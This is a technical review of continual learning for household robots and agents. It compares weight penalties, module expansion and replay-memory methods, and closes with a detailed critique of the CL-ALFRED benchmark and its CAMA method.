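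Zeno and colleagues also tested a version that records how weights in the same layer vary together. With sudden, unannounced switches between ten tasks, it lost only about 2% of its average accuracy, while the simpler version finished at about 88%. But it drew 2,500 random networks per update instead of 10, which would be difficult on a robot's computer.

Neither weight penalties nor Bayesian updates stop the last layer from making actions less likely when they are missing from recent data. On ordinary digits learned two at a time with ten shared outputs, the 2018 method scored 19.6%, EWC 19.8% and MAS 19.5%. Two versions of training with no protection scored between 19.5% and 19.7%, while joint training reached 97.5%. When Zeno and colleagues calculated the loss using only the outputs for digits in the current batch, scores rose to 52.7% for unprotected training with one common optimiser,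 46.3% for their method and 60.4% for MAS.

This matters more for the household robot than for the drone, which needs the same three steering directions in every corridor.

#### When the weights become too certain

If the loss always curves upwards, $\sigma_i$ can only shrink, and the network eventually stops learning. Zeno and colleagues report that this doesn't generally happen in deep networks, because their loss curves upwards in some places and downwards in others. Several later methods still add deliberate forgetting. In *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, each weight is either +1 or −1, and the network stores a degree of certainty about its sign. Evidence against the current sign has less effect than evidence for it. A constant pull back towards uncertainty keeps the weights changeable. The strength of this pull depends on how far back the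 network is meant to remember, and a very long memory can make the network rigid. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025) also uses uncertainty to control how easily weights change.

### Adding a module when the data look new

A network can avoid overwriting old weights by giving new kinds of data their own module. Lee, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning*, do this without task labels in CN-DPM. Each module, or expert, contains a classifier and a second network that estimates how likely an input is to belong to the kind of data the expert has learned. When an example $(x,y)$ arrives, the score for expert $k$ is

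$$N_k\,p_k(y\mid x)\,p_k(x),$$

where $N_k$ is roughly the number of examples it has handled. An untrained expert gets a score too, with a constant $\alpha$ in place of $N_k$. If an existing expert has the highest score, the existing experts learn from the example in proportion to their scores. If the untrained expert wins, the example goes into a short-term memory. Once that memory is full, the stream pauses while a new expert trains on its contents for many passes.

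The method relies on the 500 or 1,000 examples in its memory belonging together. This is reasonable for a robot because neighbouring frames are usually similar. However, the robot would have to be idle before it could pause for training.

CN-DPM's classifiers hardly forgot anything. When the experimenters chose the right expert, accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks was 55.4% just after learning and 55.2% at the end. But CN-DPM itself chose the right expert only 31% of the time, which reduced its overall accuracy to 20.1%. Plain replay scored 10.0% in the same experiment, though Jin and colleagues later found that replay was much more accurate than CN-DPM on CIFAR-10 when both methods had equal total storage. Lee and colleagues set $\alpha$ so that the number of experts matched the number of tasks, which a robot couldn't do in advance.

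More recent methods handle novelty in smaller units, such as single batches. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method that either reuses existing capacity or expands it for each batch. The resulting divisions don't always match human task boundaries, which can help because related tasks can then share weights.

Römer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE*, add small modules called adapters to selected layers of a VLA model and freeze everything learned earlier. Each layer also has a set of autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce the features they receive. They do this badly for unfamiliar features, so their error serves as a measure of novelty. For a new task with data $\mathcal D_n$, the score from autoencoder $j$ is

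$$z_j=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D_n|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D_n}\frac{e_j(x)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $e_j$ is its error, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the error's usual mean and standard deviation. A layer gets a new adapter only if every score exceeds a threshold. When the robot acts, the autoencoder with the smallest error determines which adapter to use, so the robot needs no task label.

Römer and colleagues tested CLARE on LIBERO and five real-world tasks. They report that it learned new tasks well without catastrophic forgetting while adding about 2% more weights per task. But training isn't task-free, because the score is averaged over a complete set of demonstrations for one task, and each new task gets at least one adapter even if the score doesn't mark it as unfamiliar at any layer.

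### What has worked on agents that act

| Method | How it learns that something has changed | Test on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| MAS with plateau detection | From the training loss | Simulated drone and a real TurtleBot |
| EWC with inferred tasks | From the game's observations | Atari games |
| Bayesian updates, Zeno and colleagues | Not needed | None, only image classification |
| Metaplastic binary network | Not needed | None, though it classified images from a robot-vision dataset |
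| CN-DPM | From each example's likelihood | None, only image tasks |
| CLARE | An outside signal marks each task's data | LIBERO and five real-world tasks |

In 2019, Nagabandi and colleagues applied a mixture model similar to CN-DPM's to reinforcement learning. As Lee and colleagues describe it, their system learned to predict the next state from the current state and action, and added a component when a new task appeared. It did not model the distribution of each component's inputs, which makes it harder to extend to other kinds of learning.

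Most of the other robot studies still use task boundaries. In *General policy mapping* (Yanguas-Gil and Madireddy, 2022), a simulated agent modeled on the insect brain learned to find five different objects in turn. It showed no catastrophic forgetting and even improved at earlier tasks, but it started a new layer for each task and needed to know when to do so. *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (2026) combines a weight penalty with replay, again for tasks learned one at a time. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* kept average forgetting below 5% in simulated manipulation by combining replay, added experts and protected weights. It leaves settings with fewer assumptions about boundaries to future work. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes task-free work in reinforcement learning as preliminary.

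## Replaying a small memory of past experience

A weight penalty substitutes for old data that the agent no longer has. Replay keeps a little of the data instead. The agent stores a small sample of its experience in a replay memory, and each update combines a batch of new samples with a batch from the memory:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\big[\mathcal L(B_{\text{new}})+\mathcal L(B_{\text{mem}})\big].$$

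Training on the stored samples moves the weights back towards values that support old skills, as old examples do in shuffled training. In the two-weight model, storing only example A would be enough to do this.

### Filling the memory without task labels

The agent has to decide what to keep without knowing how long the stream will be or which tasks it contains. Pooling the memory with each new batch and keeping a random selection favours recent data, because an old sample has to survive every later draw. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* used this method as a baseline on five equal CIFAR-10 tasks, with a 1,000-sample memory. At the end, the memory held 849 samples from the last task, 127 from the fourth and 24 from the first three combined.

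Reservoir sampling avoids this by making it steadily harder for new samples to get in. The first $M$ samples fill the memory. After that, the agent stores the $n$th sample with probability $M/n$, overwriting a slot chosen at random. Every sample so far is then in the memory with probability $M/n$, which takes two lines to prove by induction:

- The claim holds at $n=M$, when the memory contains everything, and sample $n+1$ enters with probability $M/(n+1)$ by design.
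- An older sample loses its slot with probability $\frac{M}{n+1}\cdot\frac1M=\frac1{n+1}$, so it is still there with probability $\frac Mn\cdot\frac n{n+1}=\frac M{n+1}$.

For any fixed weights, the average loss on the memory is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average loss on the whole stream so far. But each skill counts only in proportion to its share of the stream. In a memory with 500 slots, a skill that filled 1% of the stream gets about five slots, while one that filled 0.1% gets half a slot on average and has a 61% chance of getting none. A skill's share also shrinks once the robot stops practicing it. If the robot saw 1,000 heating samples early on, they hold about five slots when the stream reaches 100,000 samples and about half a slot when it reaches a million.

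### Choosing what to store

*Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (GSS) keeps samples whose gradients point in different directions. A small update raises a stored sample's loss only if the gradient behind the update opposes that sample's gradient. Varied gradients therefore rule out more kinds of harmful update than gradients that all point the same way.

The less compute-intensive of its two versions compares a new sample's gradient with those of ten random stored samples, and gives the new sample a score $c$ equal to the highest cosine similarity plus 1. Once the memory is full, the method considers only new samples with $c<1$, whose gradients have negative cosine similarity with all ten. It picks a stored sample $i$ with probability proportional to its score $c_i$ and replaces it with probability $c_i/(c_i+c)$. If it picks a near-duplicate with a score of 1.9,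 a new sample with a score of 0.8 replaces it about 70% of the time.

GSS did well on imbalanced streams, which reservoir sampling handles badly. When one pair of handwritten digits had ten times as many examples as each of the other pairs, GSS averaged 78.0% accuracy with 300 slots, compared with 69.1% for reservoir sampling. On balanced streams, Jin and colleagues found GSS better than plain replay on one of three digit datasets but worse on the other two. It was also worse on photographs, with 28.0% against 33.3% on CIFAR-10. *Improving Replay Sample Selection and Storage for Less Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2023) points out that GSS chooses which sample to replace partly at random, so it can discard a useful one, and that it does nothing to balance the classes.

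The derivation of GSS also assumes there are no outliers. A mislabelled frame has a gradient that opposes those of similar, correctly labelled frames, so GSS would tend to store it. The drone's memory had the same weakness, because it measured a sample's importance by its loss.

Storing equal numbers of examples for each action, as the drone eventually did, needs no task labels. Balance seems to matter most when the memory is tiny. In tests by Buzzega and colleagues on CIFAR-10, iCaRL, which stores equal numbers of examples from each class, scored 49.0% to plain replay's 44.8% with 200 memory slots, but 47.6% to plain replay's 57.7% with 500. For the household robot, balancing by action would protect the rare "switch on" action, but not the many heating frames in which the robot only walks or picks something up.

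### Choosing what to replay

An agent can also choose which stored samples to use for each update. Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, proposed replaying the samples that the next update would harm most. Their method, MIR, works as follows:

1. It simulates an update on the new batch alone, giving temporary weights $\theta^v=\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal L(B_{\text{new}})$.
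2. It draws 50 random samples from the memory and calculates how much the simulated update would raise the loss on each, $s(x)=\ell(f_{\theta^v}(x),y)-\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$.
3. It discards the temporary weights and makes the real update on the new batch and the ten samples with the highest scores.

Suppose the memory of the two-weight model holds A and a third input, $(0,1)$, whose target is −2. The model has learned A, whose loss is zero, but not the third input, whose loss is 2. A simulated step on B would raise A's loss to 0.115 and lower the third input's to 0.92. MIR would replay A, whereas a rule that chose the highest loss would replay the third input, even though the step on B already lowers its loss.

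With 100 stored images per class, MIR raised final accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.3% to 47.6%. On mini-ImageNet, it cut forgetting from 23.5 to 18.0 points, but accuracy rose only from 24.7% to 25.2%, which suggests it learned the new classes less well. In later tests by Jin and colleagues, MIR was only about one point ahead of plain replay on CIFAR-10 and slightly behind it on CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet.

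### Editing samples and storing outputs

A network that keeps replaying the same few images may memorise them, after which they teach it little. Jin and colleagues therefore edit the images. Their method, GMED, changes the pixels of a stored image $x$ to make the next update harm it more:

$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha\nabla_x\big[s(x)-\beta\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the rise in loss that MIR calculates, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit. The second term discourages edits that make the image hard for the current network, which keeps the edited image close to the original. The edited image then replaces the original in the memory.

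GMED raised plain replay's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33.3% to 34.8%, but training took 1.5 times as long. Randomly cropping and flipping the stored images instead raised it to 46.3%, or to 47.5% when combined with GMED. This method also replayed the unaltered images, so each update used twice as many images, but replaying extra images had not helped MIR. On CIFAR-100, cropping and flipping lowered accuracy by about two points.

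A robot can't use all of these tricks unchanged. Mirroring a camera image makes a left turn look like a right turn, so the stored action has to change too.

Dark Experience Replay adds information to each sample by storing the network's raw outputs $z$. For a steering network, these might show that left was the best choice, straight was nearly as good and right was clearly wrong, while the label says only "left". The extended version, DER++, also uses the correct label:

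$$\mathcal L(B_{\text{new}})+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal M}\lVert z-h_\theta(x)\rVert^2+\beta\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal M}\,\ell(y,f_\theta(x)),$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the network's current raw output. The last term helps when a sudden change in the stream has led the agent to store poor outputs, because the label is still correct. Kim and colleagues instead refresh the stored outputs during training, giving more weight to the current ones when the network is confident.

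Replaying the network's stored outputs, as DER++ does, helps most when memory is scarce. On CIFAR-10, with 50 passes over each task, Buzzega and colleagues reached 64.9% accuracy with DER++ and 44.8% with plain replay using 200 memory slots. With 5,120 slots, the scores were 85.2% and 82.5%. They also tested both methods on a single-pass stream of digits that rotate gradually while the digit classes change suddenly. There, DER++ scored 54.2% and plain replay 49.3% with the smallest memory, but the gap was less than one percentage point with the largest.

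Balaji, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Memory Replay in Large Scale Continual Learning*, also found plain replay very competitive except when the memory was small. They went further than DER++ by storing compressed activations from the network's intermediate layers.

### What a robot should store

The methods above treat each sample as a separate image. A robot can store single frames, short segments or whole episodes. A single frame is enough for the drone, which steers from the current image. Policies that also use earlier frames need segments, as does reinforcement learning that estimates values over several steps. Kim and colleagues store 500 whole demonstrations, about 2.4% of their training episodes.

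The unit of storage matters most for rare skills. Suppose heating makes up 1% of the robot's experience, episodes last 300 time steps, and the memory holds 15,000 steps. Whatever the unit, an average of 150 stored steps will come from heating, but the risk that the memory contains no heating at all depends heavily on the unit.

| Unit | Units that fit | Expected number from heating | Chance of none |
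|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 15,000 | 150 | Practically zero |
| Segment of 15 steps | 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% |
| Whole episode | 50 | 0.5 | 61% |

Segments seem a good compromise unless the policy needs to see the whole job.

A robot with two cameras that records 224 × 224 images 15 times a second produces about 300 kilobytes of raw pixels per step. A memory of 500 steps takes 150 megabytes, while 500 episodes of 20 seconds take 45 gigabytes. Video compression reduces this difference because it exploits the similarity between neighbouring frames. Aljundi and colleagues also tried compressing images with an autoencoder, which reduced the number of stored values by a factor of 9.6. However, the classifier then saw old classes only as slightly blurred reconstructions and new classes as real images, so it tended to assign every real image to the newest classes. Passing the new images through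 the autoencoder as well fixed much of this, though real images still worked better than reconstructions.

Near-duplicates waste space too. If a robot stands still for ten minutes of a two-hour session, reservoir sampling gives about 42 of 500 slots to the same view. The robot could skip frames when neither the view nor the action has changed. GSS should also reject most duplicates, because their gradients are similar. Recording less often wouldn't help, because it removes the same fraction of every view.

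Stored actions can also become wrong. A robot with a new gripper may need to close it further, but its memory still pairs the sight of a mug with the old command. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) warn in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* that matching old behaviour can do harm when the available actions change, and suggest that agents may need to forget some skills selectively. Stored actions also become wrong when the owners decide that mugs belong somewhere else. A robot therefore needs a way to delete or correct old samples, which reservoir sampling doesn't provide.

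### Replay in reinforcement learning

Rolnick and colleagues developed CLEAR, a replay method for reinforcement learning that uses no task labels or boundaries. It is unrelated to *The CLEAR Benchmark*. In most of their experiments, half of each batch was new experience and half was replayed experience. The memory stores segments of episodes, and reservoir sampling keeps or discards each segment as a whole.

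The main difficulty is that an older policy $\mu$ chose the stored actions. CLEAR corrects for this by weighting each one by

$$\rho=\min\!\left(\bar\rho,\ \frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid h)}{\mu(a\mid h)}\right),$$

where $h$ is the network's internal state and $\bar\rho$ is a cap. Suppose the robot used to press the microwave's start button with probability 0.8 and now does so with probability 0.2. The stored press then gets a weight of 0.25, so the correction gives less weight to a good action just when the robot is forgetting it.

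CLEAR therefore adds a cloning loss on replayed experience:

$$\sum_a \mu(a\mid h)\ln\frac{\mu(a\mid h)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid h)}.$$

Whatever the value of $\rho$, this penalises the new policy for giving low probability to actions the old policy often took. A similar term keeps the value estimates close to the stored ones. CLEAR thus stores outputs as well as experience, much like DER++.

Rolnick and colleagues trained agents on three first-person tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of simulated 3D environments, cycling repeatedly through the tasks. The table shows the average reward over all of training.

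| | Finding objects | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A separate network for each task** | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| **One network, no replay** | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| **CLEAR** | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| **CLEAR without cloning** | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| **CLEAR with replay only, no new data** | 31.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |
| **CLEAR with a memory of 5 million frames** | 30.3 | 8.0 | 18.1 |

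Replay accounts for most of the improvement, and cloning adds some more. CLEAR also learned an additional task equally well whether it came early or late in the sequence. An agent trained on replay alone learned that task less well the later it came, because the task made up a smaller share of the memory. On a sequence of Atari games, CLEAR did much better than EWC, which needs task boundaries.

The three tasks kept recurring, so these results are weaker evidence about skills that go unused for a long time. A memory of 5 million frames is also small only compared with the 900 million frames of training. At 224 × 224 pixels, the memory would take up about 750 gigabytes uncompressed.

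According to Meinert and colleagues, Wołczyk and colleagues later found that cloning can improve forward transfer as well as reduce forgetting. Weight penalties had made forward transfer worse in Continual World, so improving it would be an important advantage for a robot that has to keep learning new jobs.

### Letting the robot generate its own memories

A network that can generate realistic old experience doesn't need to store it. Early attempts had difficulty because the generator also had to learn from the stream. In 2019, Aljundi and colleagues found that replaying generated digits was useful even though many were blurred. But they concluded that the approach wasn't yet viable for CIFAR-10.

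Govind, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays*, use a robot policy that is already a generator. A world action model takes in camera images and an instruction, and predicts the robot's next actions, the images that will follow and how close the task is to completion. Their method, REGEN, keeps only the instructions for old tasks. Before learning a new task, it does the following for each old one:

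1. It gives the model the old instruction with real images from the new task's demonstrations.
2. The model predicts 16 actions and a future image, and REGEN feeds its predicted images back in to continue the episode.
3. Generation stops when the model consistently predicts that the task is complete, or at a maximum length.
4. After generating ten such episodes per old task, REGEN trains the model on them together with the new demonstrations.

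The researchers tested REGEN on three groups of LIBERO tasks. The model learned six tasks together and then four more, one at a time. The table gives the percentage of initial success that the model later lost, averaged over tasks and later tests.

| | Object | Goal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sequential fine-tuning** | 82.6 | 100 | 99.8 |
| **REGEN** | 26.1 | 44.9 | 17.6 |
| **Replay of new simulator episodes** | 3.0 | 15.4 | 0.0 |
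| **Replay of stored demonstrations** | 4.8 | 7.2 | −0.3 |

REGEN prevented more than half of the forgetting, but real demonstrations worked far better. For the Spatial group, REGEN also needed object layouts from the old tasks, because the model couldn't reliably generate an episode with objects that weren't in the starting image.

On a real robot arm that learned three pick-and-place tasks, REGEN reduced the loss from 96.3% to 60.5% and raised the average score on newly learned tasks from 50 to 80. That score included half marks for touching the right object, so it isn't a success rate. Each test had only ten attempts.

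Govind and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to flaws in the generated episodes. The images become blurrier as the model generates from its own predictions, and also with each new task. The actions don't always match the images either. After the first new task, 83% of generated episodes appeared to succeed, but when the researchers carried out the same actions in the simulator, 42% did. Much of the replay therefore trained the model on actions that would fail. Episodes from the simulator, where images and actions agree, worked nearly as well as stored demonstrations in two of the three groups.

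REGEN isn't task-free. It must be told when a new task begins, so that it can first generate episodes of the old tasks, and which instructions belong to those old tasks. It also trains for 2,000 iterations at each stage. A household robot could perhaps do without task boundaries by logging its instructions and generating episodes from them every night, but the errors might build up over hundreds of nights.

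### Objections to replay

A household robot's replay memory can contain video of someone's home. Compressing the images doesn't protect privacy if the robot can reconstruct them, as an autoencoder is meant to. REGEN stores only instructions, but its model still contains information about the family's kitchen if it can generate images of it. Owners can at least see and delete what is in a stored memory, which is harder with information in a network's weights.

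Sometimes the old data are unavailable. Govind and colleagues note that companies increasingly train robot models on private datasets that they rarely release. Someone who buys such a robot can store what it experiences at home but can't replay the demonstrations it learned from at the factory. Generated replay is most useful in this case, even if real demonstrations would work better.

A tiny memory may also cause overfitting. If an agent replays ten samples per update from 500 slots, it uses each slot about 200 times in 10,000 updates. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that overfitting may explain the slightly greater forgetting with their smallest memory. Jin and colleagues found that replaying extra batches per update lowered MIR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 34.4% to 33.8% with one extra batch and 32.4% with two, and they suspect that the size of the memory was the limit. Stored outputs and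 varied images reduce the problem, but a larger memory is often the simplest solution. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* reports a comparison on digits in which a computationally intensive method that prevents updates from conflicting with any stored sample scored 76.3% with 100 slots. Ordinary replay scored 71.3% with 100 slots and 78.9% with 200.

#### Whether elaborate replay is worth its cost

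Plain replay is hard to beat when every method gets the same amount of computation. Ghunaim and colleagues found this on a data stream that kept moving while the learner trained, and Prabhu and colleagues found that the result held across different computation budgets and when they divided the stream into more steps. *Adaptive Memory Replay for Continual Learning* (2024) accordingly presents a method meant to beat random replay without using more computation.

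Buzzega and colleagues reached a similar conclusion even without a limit on computation. Plain replay beat GSS and several other elaborate methods on CIFAR-10 at every memory size they tried. They argue that earlier tests had favoured those methods by using only about 1,000 examples per task, which rewards learning quickly from little data as well as remembering it. GSS was also slower, processing 0.73 examples per second compared with 3.71 for DER++. Another method, MER, needed 300 hours for a job that took Dark Experience Replay two and a half hours.

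This is a good argument against slow methods but a weaker one against DER++, which adds little computation and helps most when the memory is small. In Kim and colleagues' tests on the household agent, however, neither DER++ nor MIR consistently beat plain replay.

"Plain replay" also means different things in different studies. The baseline of Prabhu and colleagues had unlimited storage and class-balanced batches, which kept it from running out of space or neglecting rare classes. A robot with 500 slots and reservoir sampling lacks both safeguards. If its owners ask for heating once in a thousand jobs, it will probably have no example of heating to replay. Reserving a few slots for rare actions would take almost no computation.

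## Learning household instructions in sequence: the CL-ALFRED study

The household agent that forgot how to heat a mug comes from CL-ALFRED, a benchmark that Kim and colleagues published in 2024. Of the tests described so far, it is the closest to the household robot's situation. They used it to compare six existing methods with a new replay method that keeps revising its stored outputs. The agent's design dates from 2021 and is small by current standards, so the differences between methods are more useful today than the success rates.

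### What the agent sees and does

The tasks come from ALFRED, whose demonstrations were produced by a planning program and whose instructions were written by people. ALFRED has about 8,000 demonstrations and more than 25,000 English instructions, set in 120 simulated rooms, according to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022). Most demonstrations have several written descriptions, which is why the training set contains 21,023 episodes.

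In each episode, the agent starts at a random place with step-by-step directions, such as to pick up the mug by the coffee maker and take it to the microwave. At each time step, it receives five images (ahead, left, right, up and down) and its previous action. One part of the network selects the next action, and another identifies the object to act on. The network also estimates how much of the task is done, only to help training. The image encoder stays frozen throughout.

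The agent learns by imitation, and its loss adds three terms with equal weight:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{action}}+\mathcal L_{\text{object}}+\mathcal L_{\text{progress}}.$$

The first two are cross-entropy losses against the expert's choices, and the object term applies only to steps where the expert handled an object. The third is the squared error in the progress estimate.

### The two streams

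The behaviour stream contains seven kinds of job: examining an object under a lamp, heating, cooling, cleaning, putting one object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, and moving an object in a portable container. All demonstrations of one kind arrive before the next kind begins. The appendix lists five random orders, although the main text describes three random seeds.

In the room stream, the type of room changes instead, with the agent learning in bedrooms, bathrooms, living rooms and kitchens one after another. Kitchens supply 11,056 of the original episodes and bathrooms only 3,141, so Kim and colleagues cut every type to 3,141, for a total of 12,564. They used five of the 24 possible orders, all of which begin with bedrooms or bathrooms and end with living rooms or kitchens. No agent therefore had to remember kitchens while learning three more room types, even though kitchens are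 where heating and cooling happen.

The agent's memory holds 500 demonstrations, which is 4% of the room stream and 2.4% of the full training set. The training files that Kim and colleagues released take up about 1.6 terabytes, so 500 demonstrations would need nearly 40 gigabytes. They saved six altered versions of each episode to speed up training, and a robot could save space by keeping only one.

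### How the method refreshes stored outputs

The raw outputs that DER++ stores can become outdated as the agent learns. In a single pass over the data, they come from a network that has not yet trained on that example, so for an early heating demonstration they may be little better than a guess. As the agent improves, the correct label trains it to open the microwave, while the stored outputs pull it back towards its earlier uncertainty.

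The method of Kim and colleagues, Confidence-Aware Moving Average (CAMA), revises the stored outputs each time it replays an example:

$$z_{\text{new}}=(1-\gamma)\,z_{\text{old}}+\gamma\,z_{\text{current}}.$$

Each action $i$ has its own weight:

$$\gamma_i=0.99\;\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\bar s_i-\frac1{|\mathcal A|},\,0,\,1\right).$$

Here $\bar s_i$ is the average probability that the network gave to action $i$ on recent new frames that called for it, and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. Subtracting $1/|\mathcal A|$ leaves the stored output unchanged when the network's average confidence in an action is no better than chance. Clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the factor of 0.99 means some of the old output always remains. The method calculates a separate set of weights for object names in the same way.

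Suppose there are ten actions, and the memory holds an early frame in which the robot should open the microwave. The table uses invented numbers to show one update for three of the actions.

| Action | Average recent confidence | γ | Stored output | Current output | New stored output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.70 | 0.59 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.19 |
| Move ahead | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.8 | −1.0 | −0.63 |
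| Switch on | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.38 |

In the old outputs, opening the microwave scored only slightly higher than moving ahead. In the new ones it scores clearly higher, because the agent has since learned both actions well. The agent's output for "switch on" has also changed a lot, but the agent is hardly better than guessing at that action, so the stored value changes only slightly.

The full loss has the same three parts as DER++'s, and none of them needs a task boundary. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix attaches $\gamma$ to the old output instead of the current one, so anyone reimplementing the method should follow the equations.

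#### When the confidence score is itself out of date

Confidence in an action can also become outdated. According to the main text and the pseudocode, the scores come only from new frames. If the robot learns "switch on" with an average confidence of 0.9 and then spends weeks carrying boxes, no new frame involves that action, so the average stays at 0.9 and $\gamma$ at 0.79. Suppose the network's output for "switch on" in a stored microwave frame meanwhile falls from 3 to −1. The next replay would change the stored output from 3 to −0.17, moving a good target most of the way toward the output of a network that has partly forgotten the action.

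The correct label is still in the loss, which limits the harm. Kim and colleagues also found that confidence tended to be high when the agent was accurate on the replayed frames. But they compared averages over all actions, which could hide a problem with a rare action.

### How much the agents could still do

The table gives the percentage of jobs each agent completed after training on the whole stream, averaged over several orderings. Familiar rooms are those that appeared in training, but the test episodes set in them were new. EWC++ is a variant of Elastic Weight Consolidation, CLIB chooses what to store by estimated importance, and X-DER updates part of its stored outputs, which requires task boundaries.

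| | Behaviours, familiar rooms | Rooms, familiar | Behaviours, new rooms | Rooms, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sequential fine-tuning** | 9.5 | 8.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| **EWC++** | 20.4 | 26.8 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| **CLIB** | 23.9 | 25.5 | 8.3 | 10.5 |
| **Plain replay** | 26.7 | 30.3 | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| **MIR** | 30.3 | 27.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| **DER++** | 29.2 | 28.3 | 13.2 | 10.3 |
| **X-DER** | 28.8 | 28.3 | 12.6 | 10.8 |
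| **CAMA, fixed γ of 0.99** | 30.5 | 31.6 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| **CAMA** | 30.7 | 29.5 | 13.6 | 14.6 |
| **Joint training** | 60.5 | 56.3 | 24.6 | 19.7 |

In familiar rooms, no method reached much more than half the success of joint training. In the behaviour stream, plain replay closed about a third of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training, and CAMA about two-fifths.

DER++, which stores the model's outputs, beat plain replay in the behaviour stream by 2.5 points in familiar rooms and 3.7 in new ones. In the stream where the room type changed, it trailed plain replay by 2.0 and 1.2 points, respectively. Stale outputs could explain that deficit, but the study doesn't isolate them as the cause.

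New rooms were hard for every agent, including the one trained jointly on everything, so forgetting doesn't explain most of the failures there. In the room stream, CAMA's success rate was 74% of the jointly trained agent's in new rooms but only 52% in familiar ones. Some of what CAMA lost may therefore have been knowledge of particular rooms, such as where the microwave is, which wouldn't have helped elsewhere.

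Partial success was more common than complete success. ALFRED also scores the share of a job's conditions that the agent meets, so an agent that heats the mug but leaves it in the wrong place gets some credit. By this measure, fine-tuning scored 20.4% on behaviours in familiar rooms, CAMA 40.9% and joint training 65.8%. An agent can also forget only part of a job. In the heating example, after learning to place pairs of objects, the DER++ agent still found the mug and picked it up but couldn't find its way to the microwave. In another example, it had to examine a CD under a lamp, and it picked up the CD but failed to switch on the lamp. The CAMA agent finished both jobs, though Kim and colleagues selected these episodes as illustrations.

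### Where the text and the tables disagree

The paper describes the gap between fine-tuning and joint training as "51.0% and 47.5% relative drops", but those figures are differences in percentage points. The relative drop is 84% in both streams, so fine-tuning did considerably worse than the quoted figures suggest.

The tables show that CAMA did not beat plain replay on every measure, although the text also states that it beat plain replay, MIR and CLIB on all of them. In the room stream, plain replay finished ahead in familiar rooms, with 30.3% against 29.5%, and was also ahead on the share of conditions met. CAMA is probably still the better method on balance, because it beat plain replay by three to four points in the other three columns above.

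The evidence for weighting outputs by confidence is weaker still. Kim and colleagues tested a simpler version with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.99, so that each replay almost completely replaced the stored outputs with the current ones. This version did better than full CAMA on four of 16 measures, including final success in two of the four columns above, although they write that the change lowered every measure. Averaged across those columns, the simpler version succeeded in 22.4% of episodes and full CAMA in 22.1%.

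Confidence weighting did seem to help part-way through the stream. In the room stream, full CAMA succeeded in 15.7% of episodes in new rooms, averaged over tests after every stage, compared with 12.8% for the simpler version. In the behaviour stream, full CAMA led by 1.7 points.

Both versions beat DER++ on average, so the gain seems to come mainly from updating the stored outputs. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, these outputs are little more than the network's predictions from the last time it replayed the example. If half of each batch of 32 came from memory, that was about 31 updates earlier on average. Such a target discourages sudden changes but can't preserve what the network had learned by the end of heating, so the correct labels have to do that.

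Another test kept all 21,023 episodes, more than half of them in kitchens. The simpler version beat full CAMA on five of eight measures, and its final success rate in familiar rooms was 35.4%, compared with 32.3% for full CAMA and 32.2% for plain replay. EWC and MIR have identical averages and spreads in every column for this test, to two decimal places. One set must be a copying error, so neither is safe to use.

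Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. In the behaviour stream, DER++ averaged 13.2% in new rooms with a spread of 5.6 points, so CAMA's half-point lead there is not meaningful. CAMA's clearest win is in new rooms in the room stream, where it led DER++ by 4.3 points and both had spreads of about a point or less. In that test of 348 episodes, CAMA completed roughly 51 jobs to DER++'s 36. The appendix acknowledges that the improvements "seem relatively marginal" and suggests that performance depends on the order of the tasks.

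### How much of the gap is forgetting

The room stream allows a rough check because its test contains equal numbers of episodes from all four room types. Fine-tuning completed 8.7% of the jobs. Even if all of those successes came from the last room type, the agent would have completed only about 35% of the jobs there, while joint training averaged 56% across all types. The agent had just finished learning in that room type, so it hadn't had time to forget. Unless the room types that came last were unusually hard, part of the shortfall came from learning them poorly.

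The joint agent may also have had more practice. The paper doesn't give the number of passes the joint agent made over the data, and Kim and colleagues don't list joint training among their code's training modes. If the joint agent made many passes, part of its lead comes from the extra practice, as with the image classifiers.

A table of success on each behaviour after each stage would leave less uncertain, but the study reports only the final average and the average over stages. The released code saves a copy of the agent after each behaviour, so other researchers could calculate negative backward transfer without retraining.

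Learning one job may also help an agent with a related one. Kim and colleagues report that their agent succeeded at heating in 3.7% of episodes in new rooms after learning to cool things, and in none after learning to examine them. Heating and cooling involve many of the same objects, such as apples and tomatoes, and both require opening and closing an appliance. The success rate is low, but it is a reason to expect results to vary with the order in which an agent learns jobs.

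### What the test leaves out

The boundaries between behaviours are sharp. Kim and colleagues present the separate blocks as a strict test of forgetting and leave overlapping tasks to future work.

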